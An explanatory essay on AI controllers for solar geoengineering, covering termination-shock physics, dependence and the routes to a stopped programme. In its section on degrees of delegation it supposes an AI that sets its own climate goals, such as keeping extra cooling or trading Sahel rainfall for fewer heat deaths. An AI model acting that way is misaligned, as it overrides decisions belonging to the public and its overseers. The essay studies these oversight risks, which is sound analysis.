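# Irreversible dependence on AI systems that run planetary-scale climate interventions

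## What would it mean for an AI system to run a climate intervention?

Solar radiation modification (SRM), also known as solar geoengineering, is a set of proposed methods for cooling the Earth by reflecting a small share of incoming sunlight back to space. Nobody has yet used it on a scale that would change the global temperature, but interest has grown as countries miss their emissions targets, and a few researchers have begun to ask whether machine learning could steer such a programme. The programme would probably have to run for decades. If an AI system ran it, people might after some years no longer be able to run it themselves.

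People could take the job back from the AI in two ways. They could stop the intervention, grounding the aircraft and letting the cooling fade, or they could remove the AI and keep the aircraft flying under some other form of control. Stopping could be very dangerous even if the AI is easy to replace.

### How reflecting sunlight cools the planet

The Earth's temperature depends on the balance between the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it radiates away. Greenhouse gases reduce the heat that escapes. Radiative forcing is the change in this balance that an outside factor causes, measured in watts per square metre. Added carbon dioxide exerts a positive forcing, which warms the planet, while reflective particles exert a negative forcing, which cools it. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, a paper from the start-up Stardust,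 estimate that reflecting about 1% of incoming sunlight (roughly 3 watts per square metre) would offset all the greenhouse gas that has accumulated since 1850.

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is the most studied form of SRM. Aircraft would release reflective particles, or gases that form them, at an altitude of about 20 km. Volcanic eruptions can have a similar effect. Mount Pinatubo released about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, which cooled the world by up to 0.7°C before the particles fell out. In marine cloud brightening (MCB), ships or shore stations spray sea salt into low ocean clouds so that the clouds reflect more light. The effect lasts only days. Australian researchers have tested the equipment around the Great Barrier Reef, where they hope to shade the coral.

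Neither method removes any greenhouse gas. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, trapping heat and acidifying the oceans, and the particles mask the resulting warming only for the short time they remain aloft. Waxman and colleagues propose that the forcing from an SAI system should fall by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) in the first year after releases stop, and to a negligible level after about five years. If the particles had been masking 3 watts per square metre and the decline continued at that first-year rate, 1.1 watts of cooling would remain after one year, 0.4 after two and 0.02 after five.

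The particles decay quickly, so the operators must keep replacing them until the world has brought its greenhouse gases down. If the operators stopped suddenly and did not resume, the warming that the particles had masked would appear within years, an outcome known as termination shock. Waxman and colleagues still want the particles to decay quickly, because this gives people a way out of a programme that is going wrong. They also ask for a controlled phase-down that can take from a few years to a decade.

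Electricity grids raise a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. Generation has to match demand from second to second, the move away from fossil fuels makes more and more of the economy depend on electricity, and no operator can pause a national grid while engineers replace its control system. Grids already rely on automatic control, so we can learn from experience with them, while SRM is still only at the planning stage.

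### What there is to decide

*Technical characteristics of a solar geoengineering deployment and implications for governance* (MacMartin, Irvine and colleagues, 2024) separates the choice of whether to deploy SAI from the choice of how, and both from the decisions that continue for as long as the programme runs. An AI system could take over those continuing decisions.

Aircraft release particles, the particles spread and produce a pattern of forcing, and the climate responds to that pattern. The atmosphere's fastest responses take weeks, so Waxman and colleagues call for a system that can change the forcing significantly within a month. Winds mix particles quickly around each circle of latitude, so their system needs to control the forcing only by latitude, in nine 20-degree bands from pole to pole. In the simplest version, steering the planet's temperature would mean setting nine numbers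 a month, one for each band.

If one hemisphere reflects more sunlight than the other, the tropical rain belt moves, changing rainfall for the people who live under it. Waxman and colleagues estimate that an imbalance of 0.2 watts per square metre would shift the belt by about 0.2 degrees of latitude and change an index of monsoon rainfall by about 0.7%. They propose 0.2 watts per square metre as the tolerance for each hemisphere.

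Speed is a reason to let a machine run a power grid, but not stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), because a committee could settle nine numbers a month. The case for using AI is that it is hard to predict how a pattern of forcing will affect next year's rain in a particular region, and full climate models run slowly. A controller is any rule or program that turns climate measurements into instructions on how much to inject and where, and it can be a simple formula. An AI controller is one that learned its behaviour from data or simulation, or an AI agent doing the same job. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Schroeder and Hornigold, 2019) suggested that a program might learn the task by trial and error. Quan (2025) has since applied that technique to aerosol injection in simulation and judged it feasible.

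### Four degrees of delegation

"Running" the intervention can mean several things. Suppose a volcano erupts in the northern hemisphere ten years into a programme and adds more sulphate to the northern stratosphere. The north now reflects too much sunlight, the tropical rains begin to shift south, and someone has to cut the programme's northern releases until the volcanic cloud clears.

1. The AI advises. It forecasts the spread of the volcanic cloud and estimates what several injection schedules would do. The programme's scientists pick one, or write their own, and issue the flight orders.
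2. The AI proposes and people approve. It drafts a new schedule for all nine bands, and no aircraft follows the draft until a responsible official has signed it.
3. The AI acts and people may override. It cuts the northern releases as soon as the satellites pick up the cloud, then notifies the officials, who can reverse the change. If they do nothing, the change stands.
4. The AI also sets the goals. It might keep part of the extra cooling because it has concluded that a lower global temperature would be better, or accept less rain in the Sahel in return for fewer deaths from heat elsewhere.

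The power to override an AI system is less useful in a climate intervention than in a machine whose faults show at once. Waxman and colleagues point out that natural swings in regional climate can exceed the effect of the aerosols for years or even decades, so a system working as designed may look like a failure. By the same logic, a badly steered system may look fine. Officials with a veto could therefore learn little from the weather about when to use it. The paper proposes measuring the particles and the forcing directly, to within about 10%. Officials could then check whether the controller had delivered the forcing it planned, but not whether the plan was a good one.

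An AI system can also acquire goals earlier than the list suggests. A program that learns by trial and error needs a score to maximise, and that score has to set how much a degree of Arctic warming counts against a percentage point of monsoon rain. According to Waxman and colleagues, nobody has yet worked out which harms an SAI programme should minimise or how to rank them; they leave that to a wide community effort. Anyone who trains a controller before that effort is complete will have to choose the weights themselves. The AI might then pursue aims that no public body chose, even if people could override it at any moment.

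### Three kinds of dependence

Physical dependence means that the climate needs the intervention. It grows with how much warming the particles mask, and it would be just as strong if people ran the programme without AI. Hiar (2026), in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*, writes that the world would be "effectively hooked" until countries had cut fossil fuel use to safe levels and then removed the excess carbon from the air and seas.

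An intervention is operationally dependent on an AI if the staff could not run the programme by hand, or with a simpler algorithm, soon enough after losing the AI. How much control the AI has does not determine this, because even an AI that only advises may be indispensable if nobody else can produce the forecasts any more. An AI that runs the whole programme may still be easy to replace if a simple formula does nearly as well.

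Political dependence means that the AI could be removed, but nobody with the authority to remove it will do so. The official who removed it would take the blame for the next failed monsoon, whatever the cause. States that had agreed on one controller might never agree on its successor. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, a book chapter on SAI and catastrophic risk, argues that the governance of SAI would have to be near perfect for several decades to avoid the worst outcomes. An AI controller could look like a way to meet that standard, and a government that adopted one for that reason would be slow to give it up.

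Physical and operational dependence can occur separately. An AI that brightened clouds over a single reef might be irreplaceable, but removing it would do little harm beyond the reef because the clouds would return to normal within days. If a stratospheric programme followed a published formula, the planet would depend physically on the cooling, but people could still change operators. In the bad case, both kinds of dependence occur together, and people cannot remove the AI without also stopping the cooling unless they get a replacement running before too many of the particles have fallen out of the stratosphere.

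### Where things stand in December 2026

No government or company is carrying out SRM on a large scale, and there is no public record of an AI system in charge of any SRM programme. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) still describes SRM as a set of proposed technologies. Most research takes place in computer models and laboratories, and the few outdoor experiments have been far too small to show anything about SRM's effects on the global climate.

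Until recently, public and philanthropic money paid for most of this work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £56.8 million to find out whether any cooling method could be feasible, safe and governable. Harvard University cancelled its planned stratospheric experiment, SCoPEx, in 2024 after years of controversy over governance and consent. Two start-ups have now entered the field. One, the small American firm Make Sunsets, releases balloons containing sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" based on these releases.

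The other, Stardust Solutions, is much larger. Three Israeli physicists, Yanai Yedvab, Amyad Spector and Eli Waxman, founded it in 2023; Yedvab and Spector had worked in their government's nuclear research. The company has raised $75 million, most of it in a $60 million round that the venture firm Lowercarbon Capital led in October 2025, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). In May 2026 it revealed that its particles are spheres of amorphous silica half a micron across. It plans to have a particle factory, a mid-sized fleet of aircraft, and monitoring equipment and software ready by about 2030, according to Heatmap's *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*. Spector told Heatmap that roughly 2 million tons of particles would be enough to halt further warming. David Keith, a University of Chicago professor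 who favours SRM research, thinks the company's claim to have made an inert particle is almost certainly wrong.

Stardust says that it will not deploy the technology on its own, but accounts of its conditions for taking part differ. Yedvab promised Heatmap that the company would take part only under "adequate governance led by governments". In Hiar (2026), *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*, the condition is that a national government has decided that the technology is safe and necessary, which a single country could meet. Both versions of the promise are voluntary. Shuchi Talati, who heads the non-profit Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), objected in SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* that the company had written its own principles and provided no means of independent verification. In a 2023 investor presentation,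 Stardust aimed for full global deployment as early as 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. The company says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking.

The company's plans could create operational dependence even without any AI. E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* reports that it plans to seek government contracts to manufacture, disperse and monitor the particles. It is also building modelling tools. A government that bought the whole package would rely on one supplier for the particles, the flights and the measurements that show whether either is working. Waxman and colleagues do not mention AI in their requirements, but a supplier that already owned the models and the monitoring would be well placed to add an AI controller later.

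*Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, finds that states and private firms increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage while governance lags behind. A state that regarded its cooling programme as a strategic asset would be reluctant to let outsiders inspect the AI system running it, let alone replace it.

People in the field met in Reykjavík on 12 and 13 October 2026, according to the page for *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* run by ARC (Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies), an initiative of the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (November 2026) reports that more than 250 people from six continents attended and that they were deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Only a few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call to ban public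 funding of research in the field. In DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, two participants recall that nearly every conversation came back to SRM and that some attendees were pressing to move faster with fewer constraints. They also describe decisions about deployment as still to come.

Scholarship on AI-run interventions is thin. Hughes (2026) makes the boldest claim, writing in the abstract of the single-author preprint *AI for Climate Stabilization* that AI is becoming "the core operating system for planetary climate stabilization". No such stabilisation programme exists, so this is better read as a proposal than as a description. Quan, and earlier Schroeder and Hornigold, used simulations to study how a learned controller might choose its injections. Hardly anyone has directly studied how people would later remove the controller, so the evidence has to come from neighbouring subjects,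 beginning with climate model simulations of what happens when the injections stop.

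## What happens if the cooling stops suddenly?

If every aircraft in a stratospheric programme stopped flying on the same day, hardly anyone on the ground would notice for the first few weeks. The particles already aloft would keep reflecting sunlight, and greenhouse gases would warm the surface at full strength only once those particles had fallen. The speed of that warming depends on how long the particles last and how quickly the oceans take up heat. Resuming the flights in time would prevent most of it.

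### How long the particles last

After the last injection, the cooling that the particles exert declines roughly as

F(t) = F₀ · exp(−t/τ)

where F₀ is the size of their forcing on the final day, t is the time since then in years, and τ is the time in which the forcing falls to 37% of its starting value. Observations after large volcanic eruptions put τ at about one year. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, work out from this that 98% of the particles would remain after a week and 92% after a month. The forcing would take just over eight months to fall by half.

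A single value of τ is a simplification. *A Climate Intervention Dynamical Emulator (CIDER) for scenario space exploration* (Farley, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulator, a fast statistical copy of a slow climate model. Its rate of decay depends on the latitude and size of the injections. In its formula, each additional ton of sulphur dioxide yields less reflection than the one before, partly because sulphate droplets in a dense cloud collide, grow and fall out sooner. A large sulphate programme might therefore lose its cooling somewhat faster than the volcanic figure suggests.

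### Why the surface warms before the deep ocean

Climate scientists often describe the next step with two equations, one for the surface and one for the deep ocean:

C₁ · dT₁/dt = G − F(t) − λT₁ − γ(T₁ − T₂)

C₂ · dT₂/dt = γ(T₁ − T₂)

The upper layer consists of the air, the land and roughly the top hundred metres of the sea. T₁ is how much it has warmed since pre-industrial times and C₁ is its heat capacity, so the left-hand side of the first equation is the heat it stores each year. On the right, G is the forcing from greenhouse gases and F(t) is the part that the particles still cancel. The term λT₁ is the extra heat a warmer planet radiates to space. The last term is the heat that passes into the deep ocean, and it grows with the difference in warming between the two layers. In the second equation, the deep ocean gains this same heat. Its heat capacity, C₂, is more than ten times C₁,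 so its warming, T₂, changes slowly.

When injections stop, F(t) shrinks and the surface starts to store heat. It warms until heat loss to space and the deep ocean balances the new forcing, which takes about C₁/(λ + γ) years. Geoffroy and colleagues found that this fast response takes an average of 4.1 years across 16 climate models, according to Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management*. The deep ocean takes centuries to adjust. After decades of SRM it would be cooler than without it, so it would keep drawing heat from the surface and delay the last part of the warming.

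The ocean is also slow to respond to cooling, as Pflüger, Wieners and colleagues (2024) found in *Flawed Emergency Intervention* when they simulated intense warming followed by rapid late-century cooling with aerosols. If a programme stopped and warming continued for years, restarting it might not promptly return the ocean to its earlier state.

The two-layer model warms too slowly in the first months after a sudden stop. Parker and Irvine collect results from full climate models in which the forcing changes all at once. In those models, about 7% of the eventual temperature change occurs within a month, a quarter within a year, half within a decade and three quarters within a century. With typical parameter values, the two-layer model reaches only about 13% in the first year. The 2026 emulator by Farley and colleagues instead treats the ocean as a single deep column into which heat gradually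 soaks. A thin surface layer warms first, so temperatures rise faster at the start.

### When a stop becomes a shock

Parker and Irvine define termination shock as rapid and substantial warming after the cooling stops. This can happen only if the programme was producing a lot of cooling, stopped suddenly, and stayed off for many months or longer. They give rough numbers for each condition.

Researchers have not agreed on what rate of warming is too fast. Parker and Irvine compare a stop with the warming expected from greenhouse gases alone. That warming peaks at about 0.2°C per decade in RCP2.6, the most optimistic emissions scenario that climate modellers were then using, and at about 0.5°C per decade in RCP8.5, the most pessimistic. They adopt Kosugi's earlier suggestion of a limit of 0.2°C of extra warming per decade. About half of the temperature response to a sudden change occurs in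 the first decade, so an overnight stop could exceed that limit only if the programme had been providing at least about 0.4°C of cooling.

The same limit gives a pace for a phase-out, the planned and gradual reduction of SRM. At 0.2°C per decade, removing 1°C of cooling takes 50 years. At 0.5°C per decade it would take 20, but Parker and Irvine note that most people consider that rate dangerous. They argue that operators could stop a small programme at once and a large one slowly, contrary to the common claim that SRM cannot be stopped once it has started. But ending 2°C of cooling at the recommended 0.2°C per decade would take a century unless the world had removed much of the greenhouse gas in the meantime.

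That is hard to reconcile with the controlled phase-down, lasting between a few years and a decade, that Waxman and colleagues want an SAI system to allow. Under Parker and Irvine's rule, a ten-year phase-down can remove only about 0.2°C of cooling. A system could meet Waxman and colleagues' requirement and still offer no gentle way to end a programme that was offsetting most of today's warming.

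### One degree of masked warming

A worked example shows how the length of an interruption changes the outcome. Suppose a programme has grown steadily for 50 years and now keeps the surface 1°C cooler than it would otherwise be. The example uses the two-layer model with C₁ = 8 and C₂ = 100 (in watt-years per square metre per degree), and λ = 1.2 and γ = 0.7 (in watts per square metre per degree). These round values give a fast response time of 4.2 years, close to the average that Geoffroy and colleagues found. To produce 1°C of cooling, the particles must be masking about 2 watts per square metre.

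The table gives the extra warming relative to a world where the injections continued unchanged. The second column uses the two-layer model. The third uses a diffusing ocean, tuned so that half of the response to a sudden change arrives in ten years. In the two interruptions, the operators restart at the old rate without injecting extra particles to catch up.

| What the operators do | Two layers | Diffusing ocean |
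|---|---|---|
| Stop for three months, then resume (peak warming) | 0.04°C | 0.05°C |
| Stop for one year, then resume (peak warming) | 0.16°C | 0.20°C |
| Stop for good: after 1 year | 0.08°C | 0.18°C |
| Stop for good: after 2 years | 0.24°C | 0.36°C |
| Stop for good: after 5 years | 0.63°C | 0.63°C |
| Stop for good: after 10 years | 0.92°C | 0.83°C |
| Phase out over 10 years: at the end | 0.56°C | 0.56°C |
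| Phase out over 50 years: at the end | 1.0°C | 1.0°C |

A three-month gap would remove 22% of the particles but cause only a few hundredths of a degree of warming, too little to distinguish from natural year-to-year variation. A permanent stop would bring back most of the 1°C of offset warming within ten years, at more than four times the limit of 0.2°C per decade. A ten-year phase-out would still cause warming at nearly three times the limit in its first decade. With a 50-year phase-out, warming would average 0.2°C per decade, starting more slowly and ending slightly faster. Any warming from continued greenhouse gas emissions would be in addition to these amounts.

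The example also suggests that the 0.4°C threshold is too high for many programmes. Parker and Irvine compare the warming after a stop with the cooling that a given forcing would eventually produce. A programme that is still growing has not yet produced all of its eventual cooling, because the deep ocean responds slowly. The warming in the decade after a stop is therefore a larger share of the cooling measured when the programme stops. In the example the share is 80% to 90% rather than half, so an overnight stop would break the limit once the measured cooling exceeded roughly 0.2 to 0.25°C. This is still consistent with Parker and Irvine's description of their figure as an order of magnitude, "a few tenths of a degree".

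The buffer period is the time after an interruption in which resuming the intervention still prevents serious harm. Its length depends on how much warming the particles were masking and how much of it people will accept. If they will accept a temporary 0.2°C, the buffer period in the example is about a year. With 3°C masked, it shrinks to four or five months. Parker and Irvine give no exact figure but put the minimum at weeks or months. If people removed an AI controller without a replacement and had to ground the aircraft, they would face the same deadline. If the aircraft kept flying to an old schedule while engineers worked on a replacement, the buffer period would not begin, although the schedule would slowly go out of date.

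An interruption in only one hemisphere leaves less time for repair than a complete one, because it shifts the tropical rains. If the northern flights in the example stopped while the southern ones continued, the imbalance between the hemispheres would take about five and a half weeks to exceed the tolerance of 0.2 watts per square metre that Waxman and colleagues propose, ignoring any exchange of particles across the equator. After three months it would be more than twice that. The rain belt would still have shifted only slightly, about half a degree of latitude by the same paper's estimate, but well before any noticeable change in global temperature. Operators could therefore need to repair a partial failure faster than a complete one, or cut the flights in the other hemisphere as well.

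Marine cloud brightening (MCB) has no reserve of particles in the stratosphere, so only the land and the ocean would delay the warming by more than a few days. If MCB were providing the same 1°C of cooling, a three-month interruption would raise the temperature by 0.06°C in the two-layer model and by about 0.2°C in the diffusing one. The results differ because much depends on the first few weeks, which the two-layer model handles badly. Parker and Irvine conclude that substantial warming would still take weeks. Operators of a global MCB programme would have much less time for repairs than operators of an SAI programme.

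### Simulations of a permanent stop

Most of the evidence from full climate models concerns an instant and permanent stop. The standard experiment is G2, from the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP), in which research groups run the same scenario on different models. Jones and colleagues compared results from 11 models. In the simulations, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year from its pre-industrial level, and the modellers dimmed the sun just enough to cancel the added forcing. After 50 years they restored full sunlight in a single step and ran the models for another 20 years.

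When the dimming stopped, the models averaged about 1.2°C cooler than they would have been without it. All 11 then warmed quickly. The temperature gap between the dimmed and undimmed worlds shrank to 37% of its initial size in 6.3 years on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years. At that rate, about four fifths of the gap closes in ten years, which agrees well with the worked example. In the final decade of the run, most models were still slightly cooler than the undimmed world, as expected if the deep ocean delays the last part of the warming.

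In the first decade after the stop, the models warmed on average 4.1 times as fast as they did under rising carbon dioxide alone, with a range of 2.4 to 7.0 times. The Arctic warmed by about 2.4°C per decade, compared with 0.7°C without any dimming. Global rainfall increased 6.9 times as fast, but the models varied more widely, from 4 to 15 times.

The models' projections matched closely on where the warming would be greatest, which was over land and at high latitudes. Their rainfall projections varied much more, although most showed the Mediterranean, the Caribbean and northern South America becoming drier. Of the ten models that simulated plant growth, five showed no significant change in trend after the stop, four showed slower growth and one showed faster growth. Only five models had results for sea ice. All five showed faster loss of Arctic ice after the stop, but one showed little change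 in the Antarctic.

Dimming the sun in a model and then restoring it overnight leaves out the time that particles take to fall. Jones and colleagues checked how much this matters by comparing G2, which dims the sun, with G4, which uses stratospheric aerosols, in one model. The gap took 6.4 years to shrink to 37% of its initial size in G2 and 8.3 years in G4. The particles' gradual fall slows the warming a little but does not prevent it.

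*Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management* (McCusker, Armour and colleagues, 2014) describes a harsher case, simulated in a single model, in which greenhouse gas emissions followed RCP8.5. Aerosol cooling began in 2035, returned the temperature to late twentieth-century levels within a few years, and held it there until 2060, when the researchers set the aerosols to zero. Over the next 20 years the world warmed by 1.16°C per decade, about six times the rate observed since 1975. After 30 years it was nearly 4°C warmer.

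Some places warmed much faster than the global average. In the first five years, summers over land warmed by an average of 3.3°C per decade, and by 15°C per decade in some places. Five-year trends are erratic even in an undisturbed climate, so the land average was only 1.3 standard deviations from twentieth-century experience. The 20-year trend over land was lower, at about 1.25°C per decade, but it was 4.5 standard deviations from the norm, and more than six in many regions where people already struggle to get enough food. Nearly half of the land that warmed also became drier. A surplus in one region usually makes up for a poor harvest in another, but McCusker and colleagues warn that warming this widespread could leave no region with a surplus.

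Their most useful result for policy comes from a simpler model, in which they varied the emissions, the date of the stop and the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases. The amount of forcing that the stop exposed mattered most:

- With RCP8.5 emissions and 20 years of SRM, the stop exposed about 1 watt per square metre. The world then warmed by 0.2 to 0.6°C per decade over 20 years, much as it would have done under RCP8.5 without any SRM.
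- With the same emissions and 80 years of SRM, the stop exposed more than 5 watts per square metre, and the 20-year rate was 0.6 to 2°C per decade. For a climate of middling sensitivity, the rate in the first few years approached 9°C per decade.
- With the deep emissions cuts of RCP2.6, the stop exposed less than about 2 watts per square metre whenever it came, and the 20-year rate stayed below about 0.4°C per decade.

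Stopping the same programme can thus be nearly harmless or catastrophic, depending on what people did about emissions while it ran. The very high initial warming rates warrant some caution because the simple model removed all the cooling instantly. If the cooling decayed over a year, warming would be slower in the first years, but the 20-year figures would change little.

Fast warming is harder on wildlife than slow warming of the same size, because plants and animals have to move to stay within the temperatures they tolerate. Trisos and colleagues estimated in 2018 that after an abrupt end to SAI, species would have to move, on average, almost three times as fast as under moderate climate change, according to SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026). Even a species that could move that fast would be stopped if farmland or sea lay in its way.

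Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection geoengineering deployment and termination*, used several models to study extreme weather in China. In simulations from G3, an older GeoMIP experiment in which SAI ends against a background of moderate emissions, extreme heat returned within three to five years and rose above its level in the simulations without any intervention. The overshoot is surprising because in the two-layer model the surface approaches the no-intervention temperature from below, held back by a cool deep ocean, and does not pass it. The cause must be something that global averages leave out, perhaps the tendency of land to warm ahead of the sea, or else natural variation over a short period. The quick return of the heat fits the other studies, but the overshoot needs to be confirmed with longer runs.

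### Simulations of a stop that ends

In 2018, Parker and Irvine complained that modellers had studied almost nothing except the worst case, and asked for simulations of interruptions lasting months or years. Jared Farley and three co-authors ran such simulations for *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection* (2024). Starting from an existing stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) scenario, they simulated an abrupt termination, a decade-long phase-out, and interruptions of one and two years. They then trained an emulator on the results to estimate the global temperature in many other cases without rerunning the full model.

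SRM360 reports that a one-year interruption of a large programme lost about 20% of the cooling, and that the cooling recovered quickly once injections resumed. The worked example gives 16% to 20%, so the result does not seem to depend on the details of one climate model. Even a year without a single flight, which would be an extraordinary failure, would not amount to a termination shock if the programme then restarted.

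A young programme loses a larger share of its cooling. In *Physical Impacts of Deployment Interruption*, the non-profit Reflective used the same emulator to model a programme that had reached 0.5°C of cooling after ten years. Two years after the stop, the simulated world had lost 40% of that cooling, or about 0.2°C, which is still modest in absolute terms. Reflective rates the remaining uncertainty about the physical effects of an interruption as low, and describes interruptions as reversible with limited consequences if injections restart in reasonable time. That judgement is sound for global temperature but less secure for regional rainfall, where models already disagree about a full termination and researchers have simulated far fewer interruptions.

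Some effects of a programme would persist even if it ended at the right time. Tjiputra, Olivié and colleagues (2026), in *Legacy of stratospheric aerosol injection for limiting global warming*, simulated SAI in idealised scenarios where it was needed only to avoid a temporary overshoot in global temperature. They tried injections in the tropics and in the middle latitudes of each hemisphere. All could prevent the overshoot, but they had different effects on the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north. Temperatures, sea ice and permafrost around the northern Atlantic and the Arctic then followed different paths for centuries after the injections ended.

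Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz (2026), in *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios*, found a related problem while injections were still under way. They ran two 150-year simulations with the same temperature targets, one injecting mostly at 15° south and the other mostly at 30° north and south. Both met the targets. In the first, the Atlantic circulation still weakened, though more slowly than without SAI, while in the second it stopped declining. Two programmes can therefore produce similar global temperatures but leave the ocean in different states when they end. Anyone planning an exit, or judging a controller's performance, would have to check ocean circulation as well as temperature.

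### How far the results depend on extreme cases

The most alarming estimates assume that emissions keep rising for decades, SRM cancels all of the resulting warming, everything stops at once, and nobody restarts it. G2 was designed to test whether models respond alike to the same shock, and Jones and colleagues say plainly that it is not a projection. McCusker and colleagues' figure of 1.16°C per decade is for RCP8.5, and they found much slower warming under RCP2.6. Many later SAI experiments use a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario, although some of the best-known ones, including GeoMIP's G6sulfur, assume very high emissions.

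Similar assumptions appear outside climate modelling. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economics paper on how SRM could affect asset prices, assumes that nobody redeploys the programme after a termination and that the economy permanently loses productivity. This is reasonable for studying how investors might price a catastrophe, but it leaves out the buffer period. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) instead uses scenarios in which SRM declines linearly over five years, starting in 2050, 2060 or 2070, and still describes this as a rapid cessation chosen for illustration.

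Climate models also give different results for the programme while it is still running. Lee and colleagues report that holding a set of temperature targets requires injections mostly at 15° south in one leading model, but mostly at 30° north and south in another. When several models simulated equal injections at 30° north and south, one showed too much cooling in the northern hemisphere and two others showed considerable remaining Arctic warming. The reasons are still poorly understood. All of these differences carry over into forecasts of what a sudden stop would do to a particular country, so those forecasts are much less certain than the results for global temperature.

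Researchers differ on whether overstating or understating the risks of SRM is the more serious error. Parker and Irvine argue that focusing on instant and permanent stops made SRM look more dangerous than it need be. Sanderson, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks*, worry that SRM will look too safe. They argue that the usual climate scenarios smooth out wars, economic crises and policy changes, which does little harm when the climate responds slowly to greenhouse gases. But SRM acts within years, so a political crisis could quickly become a climate crisis. If researchers judge SRM mainly by idealised programmes that run without disruption, the evidence will be too favourable.

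The two complaints are compatible, since both call for simulations in which a programme fails for a reason and people then respond. Farley and his co-authors covered part of the physical side by simulating interruptions of different lengths. How long an interruption would last in practice depends on what broke, who could repair it and whether they wanted to, none of which can be determined with a climate model.

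## How likely is a sudden stop, and would AI control change the odds?

A termination shock can happen only if something grounds the aircraft and nobody resumes the flights before the buffer period runs out, which takes months for a large programme. Researchers who think the risk is small expect that somebody would restart the flights in time. Their critics reply that a disaster big enough to stop the flights might leave nobody able to resume them.

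### The routes to a long stop

Parker and Irvine examined the possible causes one at a time. They assumed that high-flying jets would deliver the particles, with the initial hardware costing $50 billion and operations costing $12.5 billion a year. In 2018 those figures were at the top of the range of estimates for a very large programme.

The first route is an attack on the fleet. Producing more than 1 watt per square metre of cooling would take hundreds of aircraft, probably flying from many airfields around the world, so attackers would have to hit many guarded sites at about the same time. Even if they succeeded, any country with spare aircraft could take over during the buffer period. Parker and Irvine recommend spreading the bases widely, guarding them as governments guard nuclear power plants, and keeping backup hardware. They concede that a cyberattack could conceivably disable a whole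 system at once.

A catastrophe could also destroy a country's ability to pay for the programme. Parker and Irvine estimated that the output of the 20 largest economies would have to fall by more than 90%, from nearly $62 trillion to $5 trillion, before a restart costing $50 billion took more than 1% of it. The United States or China could lose 70% of its output and still restart the programme alone for less than 1% of what remained. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%, and the First World War and the 1918 influenza together reduced it by 13%.

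This calculation covers only money. A severe pandemic might leave a government able to pay for the flights but short of pilots, mechanics and jet fuel. On the other hand, 1% is a low limit for emergency spending, and governments at war have spent far more.

The last route to a sudden stop is a political decision. Opponents of the programme would have to win power at home, prefer a termination shock to a gradual phase-out, and then force their choice on every other state able to deploy SRM. Parker and Irvine doubt that many opponents would want a termination shock. They point out that people who campaign against a nuclear power station do not ask for a meltdown. They conclude that no state could end SRM alone if many states were able to deploy it. They also note a drawback: countries seriously harmed by the programme might be unable to stop it, conceivably even if they were the majority.

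All of this depends on several states having the aircraft and knowledge to take over. Parker and Irvine cite satellite navigation as a precedent, since the European Union, China and Russia each built their own system although they could use the American one. The strategic rivalry that Lazard describes could likewise lead states to build their own SRM systems, but it could also lead them to develop ways of counteracting each other's cooling. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. If the reason is high costs, those costs would also reduce the number of states that could take over from a failed operator. Parker and Irvine accept that their conclusion would weaken if SRM proved much more expensive or difficult than expected.

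### When the cause of the stop also prevents a restart

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a world in which SAI holds the temperature steady while greenhouse gases keep accumulating. A pandemic or nuclear war then leaves society unable to continue the injections, and the survivors must also live through rapid warming.

The paper describes the survivors of a pandemic that has killed a large part of humanity and ended trade between regions. Once the fertiliser and fuel run out, they farm by hand, as people did for most of history, and in a stable climate they could probably manage. But if the temperature is rising by several degrees per decade, they may not know which crops to plant, because the climate scientists who could have told them are gone, and even if they know, they may not have the right seeds. Baum and his co-authors cannot rule out human extinction,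 although they call their account exploratory.

They also concede that if a broad coalition ran the programme and many of its members could run it alone, even the Second World War would not have stopped it, because the war left industry intact in the United States and other countries. A programme run by one country could fail after a local disaster, but they accept that countries elsewhere could then take over the injections and phase them out slowly. The worst outcome therefore requires both a global collapse and a programme that is masking a lot of warming.

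Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp, in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, call this a latent risk, one that lies dormant until something else has weakened society. They think it is perhaps the largest risk SAI poses. In a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities would add to the cooling from the aerosols. Once the smoke and aerosols fell out of the air, the survivors would go from extreme cold to rapid warming. Nobody had modelled that sequence when Tang and Kemp wrote.

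A solar storm on the scale of the Carrington Event of 1859 is the most awkward case for Parker and Irvine. It could reach the Earth in less than a day and cause electrical failures lasting months, possibly years. It would damage aircraft electronics, satellites and power supplies, all of which an SAI programme needs. Spreading the airfields across several continents would not help much, because the damage would be international.

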